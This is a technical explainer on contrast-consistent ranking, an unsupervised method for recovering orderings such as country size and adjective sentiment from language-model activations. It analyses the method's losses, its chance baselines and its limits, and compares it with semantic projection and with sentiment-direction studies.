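A list of N items contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or twice as many if the researcher asks each question in both orders. Eight countries give 28 pairs, or 56 with both orders. Stoehr and colleagues see this as an advantage over CCS, which needs a collection of separate yes-or-no questions. They point out that CCS can work with as few as eight contrast pairs, so a single list can supply enough pairs to train a probe. The disadvantage is that the model has to read every pair twice, once with each answer, and the number of pairs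 grows with the square of the list's length.

The single-item prompt, "The size of Russia is" followed by a mask token, avoids this. The mask token is a placeholder that models such as DeBERTa learn to fill in. The probe turns the activations at the placeholder into a score s between 0 and 1, with the same formula as in CCS. The model now reads N prompts for N countries, and the loss compares the countries using the stored activations. But no prompt contains two countries, so the probe can only find an order if the activations for "Russia" alone already contain information about its size.

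### The CCS loss on pairs and on single items

The first version of CCR uses the pairwise prompt and the original CCS loss. To turn the probe's answers into a ranking, Stoehr and colleagues give each country a point for every comparison it wins and sort by points. They break ties using the sum of each country's scores over all comparisons.

This loss encodes very little of the logic of rankings. It links the "Yes" and "No" versions of the same question but does not link that question to "Is Brazil more in terms of size than Russia?", so it does not enforce antisymmetry. It also does not link the three questions about three countries, so the probe's answers can be circular.

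The second version puts the scores from the single-item prompt into the same formula. For countries A and B, the loss is

(s(A) − (1 − s(B)))² + (min(s(A), s(B)))²

This requires any two countries to have opposite scores, which works for a list of two but not for a list of three. If Russia scores 1 and Brazil scores 0, no score for Kenya is the opposite of both. The lowest total loss for three countries is about 0.41, at scores of roughly 0.71, 0.35 and 0.24. Stoehr and colleagues describe the problem as a hard binary decision. Statements are either true or false, but items in a ranking can lie at various distances from one another, and a loss for rankings should allow for that.

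### The margin loss

Their solution is to adapt two losses that engineers already use to train ranking systems with labels. The simpler one is the max-margin loss. If a label states that A ranks above B, the usual loss is max(0, s(B) − s(A) + m). It is zero once A's score exceeds B's by at least m, the margin, and grows as A falls short of that. CCR has no label, so it computes the loss for both possible orders and keeps the smaller value:

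min( max(0, s(A) − s(B) + m), max(0, s(B) − s(A) + m) )

The smaller value always belongs to the order the scores already have, so the formula simplifies to max(0, m − |s(A) − s(B)|). This penalizes any two items whose scores are less than m apart, whichever item scores higher.

Suppose the margin is 0.2, the value Stoehr and colleagues use. One probe gives Russia 0.9, Brazil 0.6, Kenya 0.35 and Malta 0.1, and another gives the same countries 0.6, 0.55, 0.5 and 0.1.

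| Pair | Gap, first probe | Loss | Gap, second probe | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Brazil | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Russia, Kenya | 0.55 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Russia, Malta | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Brazil, Kenya | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Brazil, Malta | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Kenya, Malta | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | | 0.40 |

Both probes rank the countries correctly, but the second one barely separates the first three, and training would push those scores apart.

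Stoehr and colleagues describe the margin as the counterpart of the confidence term in CCS, because it rules out giving every item the same score. They expect consistency to come from the probe having to separate all the pairs in the list with one set of weights. The loss contains no other consistency requirement, and it would still be zero if the first probe's four scores were assigned to the countries in a different order.

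Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the margin of 0.2 can separate at most six items, but some lists in the experiments have up to ten. If ten items are spread evenly from 0 to 1, neighbours are 0.11 apart and the total loss is 0.8. The loss is also 0.8 if the items are placed on six levels, with four pairs tied. On long lists, therefore, the loss does not favour a ranking without ties over one with them.

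### The triplet loss

The triplet loss compares distances. In its usual form, labels state that an item A belongs closer to a third item C, called the anchor, than an item B does. The loss is zero if A's distance from the anchor is smaller than B's by at least the margin. CCR again has no labels, so it tries both possibilities and keeps the cheaper one. With d(A, B) for the distance |s(A) − s(B)|, the loss is

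min( max(0, d(C, A) − d(C, B) + m), max(0, d(C, B) − d(C, A) + m) )

A misplaced bracket in the paper's formula closes the second maximum right after d(C, B). With the bracket there, that part of the loss could fall below zero, and training would keep widening the difference between the two distances past the margin. The first half of the formula shows what Stoehr and colleagues meant.

In the corrected form, the loss simplifies to max(0, m − |d(C, A) − d(C, B)|). It is zero only when one of the other two items is closer to the anchor than the other by at least m. The first probe from the example falls short of this in two of the twelve combinations of an anchor and two other countries. With Brazil as the anchor, Russia's score is 0.3 away and Kenya's is 0.25 away, a difference of only 0.05, which adds 0.15 to the loss. With Kenya as the anchor, Brazil and Malta are equally far away, which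 adds 0.2. The first probe's total loss is therefore 0.35, compared with 0.9 for the second probe.

Unlike the margin loss, the triplet loss therefore penalises even spacing. It penalises scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 because the middle item is equally far from both ends, but not scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. The penalty has no obvious connection to size, since a country's area can easily be halfway between those of two others.

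An anchor and its closer neighbour could also end up with the same score, because that minimizes the distance between them. Stoehr and colleagues add another margin term to keep the two scores apart.

### The ordinal regression loss

The third new loss applies to the whole list at once. Stoehr and colleagues introduce it to avoid circular rankings, arguing that losses on pairs do not guarantee transitivity.

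Contrast-consistent ranking builds on ordinal regression, which predicts a position on an ordered scale. Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka (2019), in *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation*, estimated people's ages from photographs by splitting the task into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is older than 20 and whether they are older than 21. Adding up the "yes" answers gives the age. Separate classifiers can give inconsistent answers, for example that someone is over 30 but not over 20.

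Cao and colleagues prevent this by giving all the questions the same weights. Only the constant, or bias, differs:

s_k = σ(θ·x + b_k)

Here x holds the inputs, and θ and σ have the same roles as in CCS. As θ·x increases, each question's probability rises along an S-shaped curve. Because the weights are shared, the curves differ only in where they rise, so they never cross. If the biases decrease from one question to the next, a higher threshold always gets a lower probability. Cao and colleagues proved that training with labels puts the biases in this order. Their proof does not cover training without labels, so Stoehr and colleagues force the biases to decrease.

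CCR applies the same idea to ranks. For a list of K items, the probe gives each item K scores, where score k answers the question "Is this item's rank at least k?" The third rank out of four has the code 1, 1, 1, 0, known as the extended binary code. If rank 4 is the largest country, a perfect probe gives the four countries these scores:

| Country | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
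| Russia | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Brazil | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Kenya | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Malta | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Column sum | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |

The column sums do not depend on which country has which rank. They are always 4, 3, 2 and 1 if each country has a rank of its own, and this gives CCR something to aim for without labels. The loss has two terms:

- consistency term = sum over k of |(K − k + 1) − (sum of s_k over all items)|
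- confidence term = sum over all items and all k of min(s_k, 1 − s_k)

The consistency term is zero when the columns have the right sums. On its own, it allows a degenerate solution in which every country gets the scores 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The columns then add up to 4, 3, 2 and 1, although the probe does not distinguish between the countries. The confidence term rules this out by pushing every score towards 0 or 1. This term is 1 for each country in the degenerate solution, or 4 in total, and zero for the matrix above.

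The consistency term needs the absolute value, or a square, to work as Stoehr and colleagues describe it. Their printed formula has neither, and its sum stops one column early. As printed, it would give a total of −3 to a probe that puts all four countries in the top rank, lower than the zero for the correct matrix. Their printed rule for reading off the rank is also off by one. It adds 1 to the number of scores above 0.5, so the code 1, 1, 1, 0 gets rank 4 instead of 3. Cao and colleagues also add 1, but they leave out the first column, which is always 1.

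Giving each rank its own bias would make the probe larger for longer lists. Stoehr and colleagues wanted probes of the same size for all their methods, and a probe that could transfer from a list of five items to a list of ten. They therefore compute all the biases from a curve with two adjustable numbers. The biases start evenly spaced around zero, and training can then bend the curve.

The claim about circular rankings applies only to the version with pairwise prompts. As Stoehr and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations, the margin and triplet losses train a probe that outputs one score per item, so its rankings are transitive anyway. The ordinal loss adds the requirement that each rank contain one item.

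### Settings and cost

All versions of CCR use a linear probe on the model's last layer. Before training on single-item prompts, Stoehr and colleagues normalise each entry of the activation vectors by subtracting its mean over the list and dividing by its standard deviation over the list. This removes the effect of whatever the prompts have in common, such as the words "The size of". Pairwise prompts need the same normalisation as in CCS.

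Normalising within a list makes the scores relative. Kenya's normalised activations depend on the other countries on the list, so Kenya may score high among small countries and low among large ones. This doesn't harm the rankings, because CCR never compares items from different lists.

Stoehr and colleagues train the probe for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, using Adam, a standard optimiser, at its default settings. Each batch holds one list, which the pairwise versions process two items at a time. In the main experiments, the probe trains on the same list that it then ranks, which is possible because training uses no labels. They did not tune the margin or the other settings because they had set aside no separate lists for tuning, though early trials suggested that it would improve the results.

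For a list of ten items, with each pair in one order only, the versions compare as follows.

| Version | Prompts the model reads | What the loss compares |
|---|---|---|
| CCS loss, pairwise prompt | 90 | 45 pairs |
| CCS loss, single-item prompt | 10 | 45 pairs |
| Margin loss | 10 | 45 pairs |
| Triplet loss | 10 | 360 combinations of an anchor and two items |
| Ordinal regression loss | 10 | 10 items with 10 scores each |

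The number of combinations in the triplet loss grows with the cube of the list's length, but each one takes only a few subtractions. Running the language model usually takes most of the compute. For a list of 100 items, the pairwise prompt requires 9,900 runs, while the single-item prompt requires 100.

After training, the researcher sorts the items by score. The direction of the ranking is still ambiguous, because replacing every score s with 1 − s reverses the order but leaves the margin and triplet losses unchanged. Stoehr and colleagues consider this less of a drawback for rankings than for truth, since the order is visible either way and someone only has to decide which end is the top.

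They also present the scores as a measure of how far apart the items lie on the model's own scale. The order is safer to interpret than the distances, because the losses partly determine the spacing. The margin loss pushes any two items with close scores towards a gap of 0.2, whether one country is slightly larger than the other or ten times as large.

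## How well are size, sentiment and other orderings recovered?

In the experiments that introduced CCR, probing a model ranked items more accurately than prompting it. But the models were small, and even random rankings get a high score under the scoring used, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. The clearest results for size and sentiment come from methods that rely on a few well-chosen words rather than a ranking rule.

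### The lists and the models

Stoehr and colleagues used five datasets. Three require the model to know the order from its training. For the other two, the prompt includes a text that determines the order.

| Dataset | Lists | Average length | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic facts | 2 | 6 | Numbers by value |
| Scalar adjectives | 38 | 4.5 | "Small", "smaller", "tiny", "microscopic" |
| Wikipedia lists | 14 | 14.4 | Countries by size |
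| Synthetic contexts | 2 | 6 | People by wealth |
| Entity salience | 362 | 7.5 | People and groups by their importance in a news article |

These counts come from one version of the paper. Another version names more than 60 rankings from Wikipedia, such as planets by size, rivers by length and Puccini's operas by date of premiere.

Many of the Wikipedia lists concern area, height, length or depth, so the experiments test size fairly broadly. Sentiment appears in only one list, which has six adjectives: horrible, bad, okay, good, great, awesome. The paper mentions ranking product reviews by sentiment as a possible use, but none of the datasets contains reviews.

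A probe could get some of these orders right without tracking the intended concept. The numbers in the synthetic list are 1, 10, 100, 500, 1000 and 10000, so a probe that only counted digits would order 14 of the 15 pairs correctly and tie on 100 and 500. News articles often mention the most important people and groups early, so a probe for position in the text might do well on salience. The wealth list is harder to solve by a shortcut. In its text, one person owns 100 dollars and two others own 50 and 75 dollars more, and the order in which the six people appear is almost unrelated to their wealth.

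The probes read activations from DeBERTa-base (2021, about 100 million parameters) and GPT-2 small (2019, 124 million), both tiny by current standards. Stoehr and colleagues chose DeBERTa because it had done best among models of its type at yes-or-no questions in the original CCS experiments. For comparison, they prompted MPT-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The paper lists larger models as future work, and there appears to be no published replication on a newer model.

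### CCR against prompting

The experiments use two measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that a method orders correctly. Kendall's tau is that share minus the share ordered incorrectly, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and close to 0 for an unrelated one. Without ties, an accuracy of 75% is equivalent to a tau of 0.5.

On average over five runs, CCR ranked items better than prompting when both used the same model. The triplet loss, which compares the distances between items, did best among the CCR losses for every model and dataset. Scores were lower on the context-based lists than on the fact-based ones, and the drop was largest for DeBERTa. Among the prompting methods, asking for a whole ranking at once did worst. Stoehr and colleagues expected it to do worse than asking about pairs, but were surprised that it also did worse than asking for a score for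 each item.

One possible explanation for the strength of pairwise questions is that they tolerate mistakes. Adding up each item's wins can still give the right ranking when the model gets several comparisons wrong, whereas asking for the whole ranking at once relies on a single attempt. Pairwise questions also take more computation, so a probe on single items is useful even if it only matches their accuracy.

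The advantage over prompting doesn't extend to larger models. A probe on GPT-2 small beat prompting the same model, but that is a weak baseline, and a researcher with access to MPT-7B could prompt that instead. The paper's abstract concludes more cautiously that CCR does better than prompting or at least equally well.

Part of the advantage may also come from the prompts. Stoehr and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the direction of the ranking can hurt prompts that ask for scores or whole lists. Such a prompt may leave unclear whether the highest or the lowest item comes first, and if the model switches between the two, its scores partly cancel out. A probe doesn't have this problem, because it only needs to find a consistent scale.

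The averages are also hard to interpret. Counting every dataset equally gives the two synthetic fact lists as much weight as all 38 adjective lists. If every list counts equally instead, the context-based average depends almost entirely on news articles, which supply 362 of the 364 lists.

### What a random ranking scores

A CCR probe doesn't identify which end of its scale is the top, so Stoehr and colleagues compare both the probe's order and its reverse with the correct order and keep the better match. This makes 50% the lowest possible accuracy, because whenever fewer than half of the pairs are right, more than half are right in the reversed order. A random order therefore scores above 50% on average, although Stoehr and colleagues give 50% as the baseline.

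Four items have 24 possible orders. Two of them, the correct order and its exact reverse, get a tau of 1 under this rule. Another six get 0.67, ten get 0.33 and six get 0. The average is 0.39, which corresponds to 69% of pairs in the right order. Longer lists have lower averages:

| Items in the list | Average tau of a random order | Average pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.39 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 66% |
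| 6 | 0.29 | 64% |
| 8 | 0.23 | 62% |
| 14 | 0.16 | 58% |

Averaging over many lists doesn't remove this bonus. In the main experiments each list has its own probe, and knowing the direction of one probe doesn't help predict the direction of the next, so each list is scored in whichever direction fits better. An average tau of 0.35 on the adjective lists would therefore be about as good as guessing. Guessing would also rank about three of 38 four-item lists perfectly, because one in twelve random orders of four items is perfect, up to direction.

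The same scoring rule applies to the prompted rankings, so it doesn't obviously favour CCR. But the chance level depends on the method. If a model answers each of the six questions about four items by an independent coin flip, the better direction averages 66%, compared with 69% for a random ordering, because the answers may contradict each other and form no order. A difference of a few points between a pairwise method and a single-item method may therefore come from the scoring alone.

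A fairer test would fix the direction of each ranking before scoring, which needs only one labelled pair per list, such as Russia being larger than Malta. The remaining pairs would then show whether the probe had found anything, although a random order that gets the labelled pair right would still score slightly above 50% on the rest.

### Ceilings and missing controls

To estimate the best possible result, Stoehr and colleagues trained supervised probes on the correct order of each list and tested them on the same list. They treat the scores as upper bounds on what a probe can extract from the model with a given prompt. They argue that a supervised probe couldn't tell the items apart if the prompts were random.

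That holds only if the prompts produce identical activations. DeBERTa-base and GPT-2 small both compute 768 numbers for each token, and the longest lists have far fewer items than that. Unless the activations are linearly dependent, every possible order of the items, even alphabetical or random, has some direction that produces it. A supervised probe that ranks its own training list correctly may therefore have found size, or it may have used its 768 weights to memorise the list. The ceilings mostly measure how well each loss trains a probe. This is consistent with the triplet loss having the best results without labels but not the highest ceiling.

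Stoehr and colleagues compare CCR with prompting and supervised probes, but not with a random direction or the first principal component, the direction along which the items' activations vary most. A random direction would show the chance level in practice for the same activations and scoring, and the first principal component would show what the ranking loss adds. The second comparison is especially important because the first principal component did nearly as well as the full CCS loss in experiments by Burns and colleagues. The margin loss also rewards large gaps between scores, which are easiest to produce along directions where the activations already vary a lot.

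### One direction for many rankings

A harder test is to have a probe rank lists it wasn't trained on, so that a supervised probe can't succeed by memorising them. To find out whether a model has a general "ranking direction" that works across tasks, Stoehr and colleagues divided the lists in each dataset into four groups, trained a probe on three and tested it on the fourth, then repeated this until each group had served as the test.

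The probes transferred to new lists to some extent, particularly among the scalar adjectives, which resemble one another most. CCR did only somewhat worse than supervised probing, and the gap was smallest for the datasets with few lists. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that a CCR probe is less likely to overfit because it has no labels to memorise and must rely on what the rankings have in common.

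This is the best evidence in the paper that CCR finds something beyond an arbitrary order, but what it finds is less clear. A direction that works for both "small" to "microscopic" and "good" to "awesome" might represent intensity, but it could also represent how rare a word is, since extreme adjectives tend to be less common than mild ones. Such a general direction can't be specific to size, because it also ranks lists unrelated to size. The scoring still takes the better of each ranking and its reverse, so random rankings of four or five adjectives would average a tau of about 0.35, and the probe's results are meaningful only above that level.

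### Size from pairs of opposites

Another way to recover an ordering is to specify its two ends in words. *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) does this with word embeddings, which assign each word a vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. Unlike activations, these vectors don't depend on the sentence. The main experiments use 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, trained on about 42 billion tokens of web text.

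Semantic projection subtracts the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" and uses the result as a direction for size. Projecting "horse" and "mouse" onto this direction gives each animal a size score. Single words have quirks, so Grand and colleagues used three words for each end (small, little and tiny; large, big and huge) and averaged the nine differences. These six words take the place of labels and also determine which end of the scale is "large".

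Grand and colleagues compared the scores with human judgements for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size or cities by danger. For each combination, 25 people rated every item on a scale from 0 to 100. The median correlation between the scores and the average ratings was 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The median share of pairs in the same order was 65%. The results varied enormously:

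| Feature | Category | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Mythological creatures | 0.70 | 76% |
| Size | Animals | 0.67 | 74% |
| Size | US states | 0.35 | 58% |
| Size | World cities | 0.14 | 56% |
| Weight | Animals | 0.07 | 51% |
| Danger | Weather | 0.79 | 80% |
| Good or bad | Mythological creatures | 0.64 | 73% |
| Good or bad | Professions | 0.38 | 59% |
| Gender | First names | 0.94 | 87% |

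An accuracy of 65% is stronger evidence here than it would be for CCR. Because the words fix the direction, random scores average 50% accuracy, and with about 50 items per category they rarely differ from that by more than ten points. Under CCR's scoring, 65% on a list of five would be slightly worse than chance. Grand and colleagues also measured the chance level by shuffling the items' names on the scale 10,000 times for each combination. In 32 of the 52 combinations, both measures were significantly better than they were with shuffled names.

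Grand and colleagues split the raters for each combination into two halves, and the typical correlation between the halves was 0.94. The combinations where the method did badly weren't simply those where people disagreed. The successes don't come only from a few obvious cases, such as whales and mice. Removing the ten items with the most extreme ratings lowered the median correlation for the 32 successful combinations from 0.61 to 0.47, but it also lowered agreement between people.

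Using words for both ends of the scale was essential. With words for only one end, the median correlation dropped to 0.06. The vectors for "large" and "small" share a lot because both are common adjectives that describe physical things, and subtracting one from the other removes what they share. The contrast pairs in CCS work in a similar way.

For animals, the method recovered size but missed weight entirely, even though heavy animals are generally large. This is probably because words such as "heavy" and "light" have many other uses. The nine lines for a feature also point in rather different directions. The average cosine similarity between one line and the mean of the other eight was 0.53, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For lines belonging to different features, it was 0.095.

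Semantic projection also works on vectors from language models. With BERT, the median correlation was 0.42 and the median share of pairs in the same order was 65%, about the same as with GloVe. ELMo did worse, at 0.26 and 59%. Grand and colleagues call the method nearly unsupervised, which seems fair. It needs no ratings, but someone has to know the concept and have good words for both ends.

### Sentiment from clusters

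Sentiment can be easier to find than size because it often accounts for the largest difference between texts. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) wrote short film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it." They recorded the model's activations at the adjective, which was either clearly positive or clearly negative.

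They then looked for a sentiment direction in five ways, two of which use no labels. One uses k-means clustering to sort the activations into two groups, so that each vector is close to its group's average, and takes the direction from one average to the other. The other uses the first principal component of the activations. The three supervised methods are the difference between the average positive and negative activations, a logistic regression probe, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until changing the activations along it changes the model's output in the desired way.

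In the first layer of GPT-2 small, which is also one of the CCR models, the unsupervised directions closely matched the supervised ones. The first principal component had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the difference between averages and 0.90 with the logistic regression direction. The K-means direction had similarities of 0.83 and 0.79, and a random direction had about 0.01 with both.

Tigges and colleagues next tested whether the directions work outside the template. They projected words from web text onto each direction and had GPT-4 classify those with the highest and lowest 0.1% of scores as positive or negative. To test whether Pythia-1.4b uses the directions, they took pairs of reviews with opposite sentiment and replaced one review's value along the direction with the other's, leaving everything else unchanged. If the model's output then flips from "good" to "bad", the direction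 influences the output.

| Method | Labels | Extreme words sorted correctly | Verdicts flipped, template reviews | Verdicts flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | No | 78% | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | No | 81% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Difference between averages | Yes | 80% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 89% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| DAS | Yes | 86% | 100% | 53.5% |
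| Random direction | No | not given | 0% | 0.6% |

The unsupervised methods came close to the two simpler supervised ones, and all four were far better than a random direction. DAS flipped many more verdicts on real reviews, probably because it is trained to change the output and the other methods are not. For flipped verdicts, the table reports each method's result at its best layer. Finding that layer requires labelled examples, so even the unsupervised figures involve a little supervision.

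The directions also responded to context. The word "doubt" is negative on its own, but the phrase "Don't doubt it" is encouraging. Across 27 such examples, the negated word's score changed sign between the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small in 96% of cases for K-means and 78% for the principal component. The scores would not have changed sign if the directions only recorded which words usually appear in bad reviews.

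None of these methods uses a logical constraint. The choice of adjectives takes the place of labels. Tigges and colleagues put either a strongly positive or a strongly negative adjective in the same sentence, which made sentiment the most salient difference between the prompts, so any method that looks for a large difference will find it. If half of the adjectives had also been slang, the first principal component might have tracked slang. As with CCS, the researcher still needs at least one known example to tell which end is positive.

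This result makes the missing control for CCR more important. In a model also used for CCR, the direction of greatest variation among well-chosen adjectives already separates good from bad, so a CCR probe may rank "horrible" below "awesome" because of that variation rather than the ranking loss.

A direction can separate good words from bad ones without ranking them by how good they are. Tigges and colleagues found positive words at one end, negative words at the other, and neutral words across a wide middle. They did not find a gradual transition from bad to good, or test whether "awesome" scores above "great". The CCR study does test degree, but with only one list of six adjectives.

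A single direction may also be too simple to represent sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that the direction for a concept can vary with the data and with how a researcher trains the probe. Its experiments use pairs of texts that describe the same event positively and negatively, while varying how the language is used. Subtracting one text's activations from the other's removes much of the information about the event. The paper first identifies a direction that these differences share, then tests whether the remaining variation depends systematically on usage or is noise. These pairs take more work to prepare than a list of adjectives, because the writer has to decide in advance which version is positive, but they reduce the risk that a search finds a text's topic instead of its sentiment.

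## How far do ranking and transitivity narrow the search?

If a probe scores one item at a time, antisymmetry and transitivity don't narrow the search at all, and CCR's losses narrow it very little. Swapping the scores between items satisfies the rules and the losses equally well. The rules exclude far more when a probe scores two items together, but every order of the items still satisfies them. So when CCR recovers the right ranking, the reason must be something other than the ranking rules.

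### Exchanging the scores

Comparisons based on single-item scores are always antisymmetric and transitive, so only the loss could favour the right order. But CCR's margin loss for two items, max(0, m − |s(A) − s(B)|), ignores the sign of the difference, which determines which item ranks higher.

Adding up the loss over a whole list doesn't recover that information. Swapping two countries' scores leaves the gaps between scores the same but assigns them to different pairs of countries, so the total doesn't change. Repeated swaps can turn any order into any other, so every order has the same total loss. The table shows the four scores from the earlier example (0.9, 0.6, 0.35 and 0.1) assigned to the countries in order of size and in alphabetical order.

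| | By size | Alphabetically |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Brazil | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Kenya | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Malta | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| CCS loss on single items | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Margin loss | 0 | 0 |
| Triplet loss | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The alphabetical scores put three of the six pairs in the wrong order, the ones that involve Russia, but none of the losses is higher. The other 22 ways of assigning the four scores give the same totals.

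The ordinal regression loss has the same symmetry. Each country's row of scores depends only on one number, θ·x, so swapping this number between two countries swaps their rows and leaves the column sums and the confidence term unchanged.

All these losses treat the items alike. Supervised training distinguishes between them because its labels give the order of particular items, such as Russia above Malta. The rule for quantities that grow over time does too, because the researcher knows which state occurred first.

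### Which orders a linear probe can produce

This symmetry is a problem because a linear probe can generally put a short list in any order, and ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders. To give ten items the scores s₁ to s₁₀, the probe has to satisfy ten equations of the form θ·x + b = log(s/(1 − s)). In DeBERTa-base and GPT-2 small, it has 768 weights and the constant b to adjust, so a solution exists for any choice of scores unless the activations are degenerate, for instance because two items have identical activations. CCR subtracts the list's average from the activations, which forces the values of θ·x to add up to zero, but the constant b makes up for that.

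Far fewer orders would be available in a space with few dimensions. In one dimension, a probe can produce only one order and its reverse. In two dimensions, each pair of items changes places twice as the probe's direction turns through a full circle, so ten items, which form 45 pairs, have at most 90 orders. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (2018) takes the same approach to databases that score items on two attributes. It divides the possible weightings of the attributes into regions, and every weighting within a region gives the same ranking.

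Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Permutations of point sets in ℝᵈ*, discuss a closely related problem in which voters and election candidates are points in a space of political positions, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. A 1977 theorem gives the largest possible number of different rankings, which for ten candidates is 916 in two dimensions and 10,366 in three. Linear probes can't produce more rankings than this, because ranking points by their distance from a very remote voter amounts to ranking them along a line. But nine dimensions are enough to allow every order of ten items, and the activations have 768.

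A single probe can't produce every possible ranking when there are too many items. With 768 weights and a constant, it can generally put up to 769 items in any order. If the items come in separate lists, only the order within each list matters. A list of five gives four differences, found by subtracting the fifth item's activation vector from each of the others. A probe can put every list in any order at once if the differences from all the lists are linearly independent, which requires that there be no more than 768 of them. With more than 768, some differences are linear combinations of others, so the probe can't freely choose which item in each pair scores higher.

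This matters for the experiments in which a probe trained on three quarters of the lists and then ranked the rest. The fuller version of *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* has 69 lists from Wikipedia and a sixth dataset, with 805 lists of five product reviews each. Using the average list lengths in that version, the numbers of gaps are roughly these:

| Dataset | Items | Gaps in all lists | Gaps in three quarters of the lists |
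|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar adjectives | 170 | 132 | 99 |
| Wikipedia lists | 637 | 568 | 426 |
| Entity salience | 2,715 | 2,353 | 1,765 |
| Product reviews | 4,025 | 3,220 | 2,415 |

A probe could put all the training lists in any combination of orders for the adjectives and the Wikipedia lists, but not for the reviews. There are about 10^1,674 ways to order 805 lists of five, and a linear probe in 768 dimensions can produce fewer than one in 10^500 of them. Sharing one set of weights across the review lists therefore narrows the search, although this is because of the number of lists rather than a rule about rankings.

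Probes transferred well among the reviews, as they did among the adjectives. The adjective training lists alone would have allowed any order, so the probes' success on new lists must come from something that makes certain directions easier to find.

### Which order training finds

The margin loss favours directions along which the items differ a lot. While two scores are less than the margin apart, their loss is m − |s(A) − s(B)|, and training reduces it by moving the higher score further above the lower one. The random initial weights determine which item starts higher. That order reverses only if updates from other pairs, which share the same weights, are strong enough to move one item past the other.

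While all the gaps are below the margin, minimising the total loss means maximising the sum of the absolute gaps. Finding the first principal component means maximising the sum of the squared gaps, for weights of a fixed length. The two searches are therefore similar, at least early in training. Both have a good chance of finding size if it is the main difference between the prompts, but are likely to rank the countries by familiarity if the prompts differ more in that.

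The confidence term gives CCS a similar bias. On a set of film reviews, Schouten and Bloem found that probes trained only on the confidence term had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component. Probes trained only on the consistency term pointed almost entirely away from the directions of greatest variation.

Other losses do about as well as CCS. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) tested several on five datasets, using activations from three models. The average accuracy was 71.1% for CCS, 73.1% for the first principal component of the differences within contrast pairs, and 63.9% for random directions. On DeBERTa, random directions reached 72.9%, compared with 77.4% for CCS. The best new loss averaged 75.6%, but Fry and colleagues used labels to choose one of its settings. They conclude that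 CCS succeeds because of the contrast pairs rather than the formula of the loss.

The principal component had an average cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the CCS directions, and CCS directions from different random starts had a similarity of 0.78 with one another. Many directions can therefore separate true from false answers about equally well, so finding one doesn't show that the loss has only one solution.

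### What the ranking losses exclude

The losses do rule out some features, mainly those that give many items nearly the same score. Suppose a probe tracks whether a country is in Europe, and five of the ten countries on a list are. The five European countries form ten tied pairs, and so do the five others. Each tied pair adds the full margin of 0.2, for a total loss of 4, whereas ten evenly spaced scores have a loss of 0.8. The margin loss therefore favours graded features over two-valued ones, which is useful if the target is size and the most salient feature is a category. This protection is weak because a probe can break the ties by mixing in a second feature.

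The loss can also penalise a probe that tracks the intended quantity. Brazil has about half of Russia's area, Kenya about a thirtieth, and Malta almost none. If a probe's scores were proportional to area, Kenya and Malta would be about 0.03 apart, which gives a loss of about 0.17, while the alphabetical scores in the table have a loss of zero. A probe can avoid this penalty by tracking something like the logarithm of area, which spreads out small countries, but the loss imposes that spacing whether or not the model represents size that way.

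Even this preference for well-separated scores weakens on longer lists, where the scores can't all be at least 0.2 apart. The limit is five items, because six would need scores of exactly 0 and 1 at the ends, and the function σ approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them.

### Comparisons between two items

Transitivity excludes many patterns of answers when a probe reads two items together, because its answer for one pair does not determine its answer for another. Eight countries give 56 questions if each pair appears in both orders, so a probe that answers "Yes" or "No" to each can produce 2^56 patterns. Antisymmetry links the answers for the two orders of each pair, so only 28 answers can vary independently and 2^28 patterns remain. Transitivity then leaves only the patterns that match a ranking of the eight countries.

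| Items | Pairs | Patterns of wins | Orders | Share that is transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 8 | 28 | 268,435,456 | 40,320 | 1 in 6,658 |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | 1 in 9.7 million |

All 40,320 orders of the eight countries remain possible under transitivity, including the alphabetical one. Specifying a pattern of 28 wins and losses takes 28 bits, and specifying an order takes 15.3. Transitivity supplies 12.7 of the 28 bits, and the remaining 15.3 have to come from the model's activations or from the researcher.

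Transitivity is more useful as a test than as a training rule. If coin flips decided every comparison between eight countries, the answers would be transitive only about once in 6,658 attempts. So a probe that gives transitive answers without having been trained on transitivity is probably reading some single scale, though the test doesn't identify which one. Transitive answers are weak evidence if the probe was trained on the rule.

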